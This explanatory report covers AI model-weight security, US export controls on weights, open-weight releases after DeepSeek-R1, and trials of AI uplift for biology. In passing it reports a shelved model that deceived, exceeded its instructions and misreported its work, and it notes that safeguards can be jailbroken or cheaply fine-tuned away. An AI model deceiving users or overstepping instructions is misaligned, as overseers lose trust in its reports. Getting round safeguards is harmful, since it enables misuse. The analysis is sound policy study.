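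Staff who move between rivals take what they know with them, even when they copy nothing. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid people to work for a competitor. As Brundage argued, competition for researchers also discourages developers from adopting the strictest security measures, such as travel bans and monitoring. Nobody has measured how many researchers leave because of such measures.

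### Security promises that depend on rivals

The clearest sign of pressure is in companies' promises. Anthropic's safety policy requires a security standard called ASL-3 for models above a certain level of risk. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, including employees with access to the systems that process the weights. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so Anthropic promised less than SL3 on this point.

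The timing suggests that Anthropic did not want to delay the release until it could meet the standard as originally worded. It does not prove that competition was the reason, since the original promise may have been too ambitious. Anthropic also introduced over 100 security controls under ASL-3, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Even in its weaker form, the standard may have led the company to do more than it otherwise would have.

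Some companies have made their safety promises explicitly conditional on what other developers do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

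Such conditions are defensible when the rival has published its weights. RAND points out that guarding copies of a model is pointless once anyone can download it. Guarding an equally capable model is then nearly as pointless. The conditions are harder to defend when the rival has a closed model and has guarded it badly. The capability is still contained until someone steals that model, and a second poorly guarded model with the same capability makes theft more likely. If every company matches the least careful one, security falls everywhere, and each company can point to the others as its excuse.

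### Why rivals also guard their secrets

Competition can also improve security, because a company that spends billions of dollars on a model does not want a rival to get it for nothing. OpenAI cited competition as well as safety when it declined to describe GPT-4's design in 2023, although it had published the methods behind GPT-3. Google kept its chip designs secret for commercial reasons, and xAI went to court over its files. Without rivals, these companies would have had less reason to hide their methods, and more of their researchers would probably have published them.

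But commercial secrecy protects against only some thieves. A company loses most when a direct competitor gets its methods, so it has good reason to watch departing staff. It loses much less when a criminal gang uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, because the hospitals bear most of the harm. It may lose no customers when the thief is a foreign intelligence service that never sells a product. SL3 to SL5 are designed to stop these gangs and intelligence services, and meeting those levels requires a company to give up the most speed.

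A model's commercial value also fades faster than its danger. A developer that releases a better model every few months has little business reason to spend heavily protecting last year's weights. Mensch could play down the Miqu leak partly because Mistral had moved on to newer models. But a model that can help someone hack a power company is just as capable of doing so after its developer replaces it, until the company fixes its systems.

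## From January 2025: export controls on closed model weights

In its final days, the Biden administration tried to control where developers could send the weights of their most capable models. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which mainly limited how many AI chips most countries could buy but also required a licence to export certain weights. Under President Donald Trump, the department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. It formally rescinded the framework in November 2026.

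### Why the bureau wanted to control weights

The bureau argued mainly that nobody can undo a leak of model weights. A terrorist group that got the weights might keep the model's full abilities permanently. The bureau cited assessments by American intelligence and homeland security officials that AI could help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks.

The bureau also wanted time to prepare, and expected the controls to let people understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread around the world. This is close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer. In the framework's chip limits, the bureau capped the computing power that approved foreign data-centre companies could install so that they would stay about 12 months behind what the most advanced models required.

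The bureau added no restrictions on foreigners' access to American models through apps and APIs. It hoped this access would spread the benefits while the weights stayed in secure places.

### What the control covered

The framework added a category, 4E091, to the export control list to cover the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Exporting them to any country required a licence. The bureau would normally grant one for 18 friendly countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse one for anywhere else. The category also covered closed models trained abroad on chips subject to American export law, which many foreign developers use.

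The bureau chose training compute because it roughly predicts how capable a model is, though it said it would consider better measures. It left out models trained with less than 10^26 operations because companies already stored those models' weights worldwide and foreign developers had similar models. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), reports that the bureau did not believe any existing model met the criteria.

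The framework also explains how to count the operations. For each weight, running a simple model on one token takes a multiplication and an addition, so a model with N weights needs 2N operations. In training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes

C = 6ND

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10^23 operations. A model with a trillion weights would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these models N is the number of weights used per token. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights per token. It trained on about 30 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 5.8 × 10^24,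 the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Threshold for 4E091 | 10^26 | 100% |

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 five days after the framework appeared in the Federal Register. Epoch AI estimates that the threshold was 25 times R1's training compute. The control would not have covered R1 or Kimi K2.5 even if their developers had kept them closed. A threshold based on compute works better for leaders that spend heavily on training than for followers that get similar results with less compute.

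### A threshold tied to the best open model

The bureau exempted all published weights. It also exempted closed models that had taken less compute than someone would need to match the best open model, using the most efficient published methods. If C_open is that amount, the effective threshold was

max(10^26, C_open)

For example, if matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer could freely export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a better one.

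However, the exemption compared compute rather than capability. Suppose an open model is as capable as a closed one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, but published methods can reproduce the open model with only 10^25. C_open is then 10^25, and the threshold stays at 10^26. Export controls still cover the closed model, even though anyone can download an equally capable open one.

Companies could also train an open model further and keep the result closed. The new weights stayed exempt unless the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of C_open, whichever was higher. (The framework's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) A company could therefore add six times the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 to an open model and export the result without a licence.

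The bureau had also anticipated distillation. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model (the teacher), the developer had to count the compute used to generate that data. If the teacher was closed, the developer also had to count all the compute used to train it. A student trained with 4 × 10^24 operations on the answers of a closed teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 would therefore exceed the threshold.

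This made it harder to get around the control through distillation, but the student model's developer could still avoid it by publishing the weights. The compute behind answers that users had already posted online, like the ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna, did not count toward the student's total. The calculation would often have been impractical anyway, because a follower rarely knows how much compute a rival's closed model took.

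### Security conditions abroad

A licence exception let companies based in the US or the 18 friendly places keep controlled weights in most of the world without applying for a licence. It excluded Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The data centre also had to meet detailed security conditions, including:

- a yearly outside audit against the US government's "FedRAMP High" standard for cloud security
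- no windows in the rooms that held the main servers
- guards on patrol at all hours, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response
- storage of the weights on machines that no other organisation used
- a programme to detect insider threats, and background checks that ruled out anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, army or intelligence services
- monitoring and limits on how fast data could leave through each interface

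If an interface was fast enough to let out the whole model within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For the 3.6-terabyte model in Brown and colleagues' example, the threshold would be about 20 gigabytes a day. Their service with text and images sends 31 gigabytes a day, so it would have needed such an API. Their text-only service would not, because stealing the weights would take 188 days even if the thief compressed them by a factor of 32.

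These conditions applied only to exports, so a developer that kept its weights in the US did not have to meet them. Export law normally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country, but the bureau waived this rule for weights at companies based in the US or the friendly places. The control therefore added little protection against theft inside the American offices where most of the leading developers' staff work.

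### What the control could catch

| Case | Treatment under the framework |
|---|---|
| An American developer stores controlled weights in its own data centre in Brazil | No licence needed if the data centre meets the conditions |
| The developer gives a copy to a Brazilian company | Licence needed, and the bureau would normally refuse it |
| The developer sells answers to Brazilians through an API | No new restriction |
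| The developer publishes the weights | No control |
| A Chinese developer trains a model with 5.8 × 10^24 operations | Below the threshold |
| An intruder copies the weights from a server in California | Illegal, but a thief does not apply for a licence |

The control could stop law-abiding companies from sending weights to risky places and make them protect the copies they kept abroad. It might therefore have delayed theft, but it did not restrict release and barely affected imitation.

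*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the control "largely symbolic", above all the one for published weights. The exemptions may also have given developers a reason to publish. Giving a Brazilian bank a private copy of a model to run on the bank's own computers requires a licence that the bureau would normally refuse, but publishing the weights for everyone, including the Chinese army, requires no licence. A sufficiently capable open model could also raise the threshold and so free other developers' closed models from control.

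This incentive would probably have been weak for the largest closed developers. They earn their money through apps and APIs, which the framework did not restrict, and publishing their weights would put that income at risk. The incentive would have mattered more to companies like Mistral that let some customers hold a copy of the weights. Since the Commerce Department never enforced the control, there is no evidence of how developers would have responded.

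The bureau exempted open weights partly because American export rules already generally excluded published technology. It also argued that open weights helped small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and that the benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. NTIA, another agency in the Commerce Department, had recommended in 2024 that the government monitor the gap between open and closed models and reconsider its approach if the risks crossed set thresholds.

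The security conditions also had an advantage over the voluntary promises that developers tie to their rivals' behaviour, because every company that wanted to store controlled weights abroad would have had to pay for the same protection, and none could have gained by doing less. The bureau could have got this benefit without restricting chip sales to most of the world, which was the more controversial part of the framework.

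### A rule that nobody enforced

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework, and until January 2026 to meet the security conditions for weights. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it had told staff not to enforce any of the framework. It called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), Nvidia had argued that the framework would manipulate markets and undermine American leadership. Nvidia sells chips, so it had little reason to care about the part on weights.

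The announcement did not repeal the framework. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that the bureau sent the White House a rule in February 2026 that was expected to rescind parts of the framework, but withdrew it in March. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, about the decision not to enforce the framework. In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the framework was still legally in effect, and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

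The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their exports of chips and weights against the framework, because the government has five years to act on a violation. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the terms for exporting weights were still in the federal regulations on 7 August 2026.

The uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It formally rescinded the framework's implementing regulations after 22 months. The US apparently no longer has an export control written specifically for model weights.

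### Remote access, distillation and open weights

The November rule instead deals with a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can rent time on them in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. They also need one to send such chips to non-American customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

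*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. But the idea predates the scandal. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology.

Limits on renting chips can slow a follower that wants to train a large model from scratch. They do much less against distillation, because a follower can still send questions to an American model and needs less computing to learn from its answers. American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, but their advisory did not create a legal ban. Export law is also poorly suited to stopping distillation, because the developer sells the answers lawfully and may not know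 who is really buying them.

The Trump administration has mostly encouraged open weights. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (ETO AGORA, 2025), it calls for leading American open models, arguing that they help startups, researchers, and organisations with data too sensitive to send to an outside company.

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a framework for testing frontier models before release. In August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the testing would be voluntary and would exempt open-weight models, although officials were considering whether to include them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models after the commotion over Chinese ones.

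That may be a sound way to compete with China, but it applies the reviews to closed models. A review before release is more useful for an open model, because its developer cannot withdraw it afterwards.

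## 2025 to 2026: DeepSeek-R1 and release under market pressure

On 20 January 2025, five days after the US published its controls on closed weights, DeepSeek put the weights of its new model R1 online for anyone to download. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which funds its research. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. This makes it much better at mathematics and programming than earlier chatbots. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but kept the weights closed and hid the full reasoning from users.

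DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and sell the model with almost no conditions. It also published six smaller models it had trained on R1's output, and a paper explaining the method.

### How R1 compared with o1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, taking o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
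|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces, share of human programmers beaten | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming but did worse on factual questions. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

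The method needed surprisingly little human help. DeepSeek started with V3, a language model it had already built, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer i received a reward r_i. The training software then compared each answer with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

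Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to write out a worked solution. An early version called R1-Zero, trained with this method alone, went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME. DeepSeek then added further training to make the traces readable and improve the model at other tasks.

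OpenAI had shown that models could learn to reason in this way, but had not explained how. DeepSeek's paper described a method other developers could follow. Within a week, researchers at Berkeley spent about $30 using a similar method to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle, though that skill is much narrower than R1's.

The January version of the paper contained no dedicated safety tests. DeepSeek added them later, and Guo and colleagues rated R1 by itself as moderately safe, about equal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found it safer with DeepSeek's system for filtering risky conversations, but someone who runs the downloaded weights can leave that filter out. They also acknowledged that users could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, that its reasoning made those instructions more workable, and that fine-tuning could weaken its protections.

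Competition with OpenAI probably affected the timing of R1's release more than DeepSeek's decision to publish its weights. DeepSeek had published model weights since 2023, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had described openness as more a cultural choice than a commercial one. But OpenAI's o1 gave the company a target, which it reached in just over four months. DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which any developer with a comparable starting model could have afforded.

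### Rivals begin to publish

Eleven days after R1's release, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's Sam Altman whether the company would consider publishing weights. Altman answered that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy, but added that some colleagues disagreed and that the matter was not OpenAI's highest priority (Willison, 2025). He also expected OpenAI to keep "less of a lead" than in earlier years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*.

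Several developers changed course within months.

| Developer | Practice before R1 | Main open release in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Mostly open | Qwen3, April |
| Baidu | Best models closed | Ernie 4.5, June |
| Moonshot AI | Best models closed | Kimi K2, July |
| Z.AI | Smaller models open, best ones closed | GLM-4.5, July |
| OpenAI | No open language model since GPT-2 | gpt-oss, August |

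Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, is the clearest case of DeepSeek's influence. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that open models would fall behind. In February 2025 he announced that Baidu would publish its next models, and told investors that the company had learned from DeepSeek how much openness helps adoption. Alibaba's releases are weak evidence of DeepSeek's influence because it had published Qwen models since 2023. Moonshot and Z.AI fall in between, because they faced a free rival that was better than much of what they sold but may have had other reasons to publish.

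OpenAI also had several reasons to release an open model. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and that OpenAI's shrinking lead made a wholly closed approach harder to justify. OpenAI still postponed the model twice, explaining that once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). It published gpt-oss on 5 August, after testing what a malicious user could achieve by fine-tuning it for biology. Two days later it released GPT-5, a better model, as a closed model.

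The US government joined the competition in July 2025, when the Trump administration's AI Action Plan argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. The administration wanted those standards to be American, but let each developer decide whether to publish its models.

### What a follower gains by giving weights away

Google and Facebook gave away email and social networks and made money from users' attention. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) observes that Chinese companies have taken up this approach, while the leading American AI developers have abandoned it and sell access.

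A simple inequality shows why a company's position matters. Let S be the yearly income that a model brings in if its developer keeps control of it, k the share of that income the developer would keep after publishing the weights, and G what it would gain elsewhere. Publishing pays if

G > (1 − k)S

Suppose k is a half and G is $100 million. A follower whose model would earn $20 million gives up $10 million and comes out well ahead, while a leader whose model earns $10 billion would lose $5 billion. These figures are invented, but S really does differ between leaders and followers, because few customers will pay much for the fifth-best closed model.

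A company can gain from releasing an open model in several ways. Alibaba rents out computers, so it can earn money when people run its Qwen models on them. Programmers who build on a model improve it and write software that works with it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts over 100,000 models derived from Qwen. A well-known open model also helps a company recruit researchers and raise money.

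A shortage of chips also makes publishing more attractive. A company with too few chips cannot serve millions of customers, but it can let them run the model on their own machines. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China's support for open weights as partly a response to this shortage, which leading Chinese founders think leaves the country about two years behind the US. Open models also give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. Z.AI trained its open model GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's chips.

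Publishing a model's weights also hurts the leading developer. Any hosting company can then sell the model's answers, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Customers have less reason to pay the leader's price for a slightly better model. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3, the successor to o1, by 80 per cent. It credited more efficient software, so the cut does not prove that DeepSeek made OpenAI lower its price.

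It is unclear whether the strategy makes money. Stanford HAI, a research institute that compared four families of Chinese open models, considers the long-term viability of the business plans behind them uncertain. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on competition with China, says leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. If the developers need this support, rivalry between governments explains part of the apparent rivalry between companies.

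### When competition closes models

Meta, by contrast, moved away from open release. It had been able to publish Llama without undercutting its own sales because it did not sell access to its models. After Llama 4 was poorly received in April 2025, Meta spent billions of dollars on a new laboratory and on hiring researchers from its rivals. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark in its own apps. According to aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, it was the company's first closed proprietary model.

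Zuckerberg's safety concern may be sincere, but Meta's commercial incentives had also changed. Meta would gain less from publishing because programmers increasingly built on Qwen and DeepSeek. A much more expensive model was also worth more to Meta if only Meta's apps had it. Publishing it would have given the results of Meta's spending to every competitor, including the Chinese companies that had overtaken Llama.

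Chinese developers respond to the same incentives as they catch up. Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 models in 2025 but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, closed. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The Chinese government may add its own limits. Cheung and Wang expect it to allow the free release of basic models, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

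Rivalry therefore tends to push companies that are behind to open their models, and companies that are ahead or have large costs to recover to close theirs. The closed models don't offset the open ones for defenders, whose head start ends, at the latest, when the first developer publishes a dangerous capability. If nine companies close their models and a tenth publishes an equivalent, defenders have no more time than if all ten had published that day. Meta's change of policy lengthens the head start only if nobody else was ready to publish a similar model, and by 2026 several companies were.

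### Shorter tests and late reports

Competition can also push companies to release closed models sooner. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

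Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, so a shorter testing period need not mean weaker tests. But automated tests mainly cover dangers that someone has already thought of. METR, an independent organisation that examined o3 before release, said it had worked in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and so might have underestimated the model.

Companies also published safety reports late, or not at all.

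| Model or product | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | August |

Google said its March release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a separate report. Even if a company tested its model on time, a late report meant that hospitals, banks and software companies learned what the model could do only after users had been trying it for weeks.

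Rushing out a closed model is less serious than rushing out an open one, because the developer can still add filters or withdraw the model. But if a company launches three months early to beat a rival, imitators can start collecting the model's answers that much sooner.

OpenAI's framework has a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements after a careless competitor's release, and by September 2026 a rival had arguably triggered it. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Z.AI's newest open model could build software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A single release can give every developer with such a clause a reason to relax its requirements, even if that developer's own model is more dangerous in other ways.

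### Models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom. In August it slowed work on its Astra model because early tests suggested Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had made such a commitment over hacking before. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced better monitoring and tighter security for the company's research systems. OpenAI also paused some other model work.

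Anthropic did not join OpenAI in delaying. In February 2026, it had dropped its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its ability to control them, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted in August that its safeguards were good enough to continue, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI thus accepted a delay while investors were comparing it with its closest rival. But a disaster just before the sale would also have been very expensive, so the delay may have served OpenAI's financial interests.

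The delay was probably short, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after Axios reported the slowdown. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model did reach the Critical level, and the company had significantly strengthened its protections against misuse. OpenAI published the overview on the day of the release, unlike the late reports of 2025.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns, Reuters reported in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar". It showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking with the user, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

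The cancellation shows that internal tests can stop a launch even in a close race. But the safety problem was also a product defect, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it kept its place in the market without the update. A company would find it harder to cancel a model that obeys its users perfectly, including those who want to attack a power company, when a rival is about to release an equally capable one.

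Many people inside the companies doubt that their company can slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that they were worried about intense competition as well as the speed of progress. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

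### The open letter

Four days earlier, on 24 July, a group of companies had published a letter because they feared that the US government might ban Chinese open models or restrict open weights in general. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter, which 235 companies had signed by early August.

The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier and let many researchers look for flaws. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They respond that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength, and that closed models can also fail or be hacked. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, while accepting that governments may act against unlawful copying.

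The argument about defenders is reasonable, but it leaves out timing. Defenders could get access to a strong model before its developer publishes the weights, as Z.AI's security partners did with GLM-5.3. The letter supports testing but proposes no test that a model must pass before publication. It also asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for a product its maker can recall, but developers cannot recall published weights.

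Most signatories had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models trained by other companies, and DoorDash, a food delivery company, uses Chinese open models. Meta signed three months after launching its closed model. Google and OpenAI also signed, although both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Signing did not commit any of the companies to publishing anything.

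Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that the company had never called for a ban on open weights, but he warned of cyber and biological attacks and called for action against large-scale distillation. This position also suits Anthropic's business, since the company sells only closed models.

### American companies and Chinese models

By then many American companies depended on models that a ban would have covered. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap" (The Wire China, 2025). In April 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees began to investigate this reliance and chose Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, as examples.

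Their report of 20 November gives an idea of the scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an Airbnb assistant built on Qwen and run on servers in the US handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. This fits the commercial logic of open weights, since Alibaba gained a well-known user without direct payment. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the committees found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track.

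The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American telephone companies installed its cheap hardware, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove it. The comparison is only partly apt. Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen on an American server, and having trained the model does not in itself let Alibaba see the conversations. But a model could contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and a company that has built one into many products can take months to replace it. Some of the evidence is classified, so the public cannot judge all of it.

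The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.AI's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. This is the more important figure in the report for misuse, because criminal gangs as well as companies can afford it.

The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring companies to record which models their products contain, and building American open models to replace the Chinese ones (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). American replacements could reduce the risk of hidden Chinese influence, but they would not lengthen defenders' head start. Attackers could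 download them just as easily, and if they were better than the Chinese models, dangerous capabilities would become public sooner.

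## 2025 to 2026: biological capabilities in models that anyone can download

Open models have been improving at biology as well as programming, but a head start of a few months is worth less in biology because defences take much longer to build. A software company that learns of a flaw can often publish a fix within days or weeks, though its customers may take longer to install it. Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, yet the first fully tested ones reached the public in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and the world waited much longer for enough doses. Governments would also need years to make every company that sells synthetic DNA screen its orders, or to stockpile protective equipment.

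In the earlier example, an imitator releases a model five months after defenders get access to the original. If defenders need eight months to prepare, they are exposed for three months, and delaying the imitator by three months would prevent that. If they need three years, the same delay only shortens the exposed period from 31 months to 28.

Attackers are slower in biology too, because someone who downloads a model still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The main dispute is over how far AI can make up for a lack of skill.

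### Protections added as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against its use for biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The company said it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make such weapons (quoted in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*). Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's own trials, in which AI gave novices a notable advantage on tasks about acquiring bioweapons, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The same paper notes that earlier trials of this kind were extremely small, some with eight to ten participants.

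On 17 July OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent, a model that can operate a web browser and other software, by treating it as having "High" biological capability. OpenAI uses that label for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

Both companies acted as a precaution, without having shown that their models were that dangerous. They had some reason to worry, because earlier that year OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). But a model that answers written questions well may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory.

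### Whether AI helps novices

In one of the first trials, RAND had teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model from summer 2023 and some with only the internet. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability. A small early trial of GPT-4 also found no significant effect, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

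*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that modelled the production of a virus, without a teacher or written protocols. About half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the rest had only the internet.

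Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. People in the AI group also tended to get further before they stopped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues later combined the results and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Their 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

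Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is better evidence against a very large benefit, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models, the same generation that had prompted Anthropic and OpenAI to add protections.

The results were very different on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This suggests that keeping a model closed did not by itself stop determined users from getting its knowledge, though the finding is weak evidence about Anthropic's new protections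 because only 11 per cent of participants used Opus 4.

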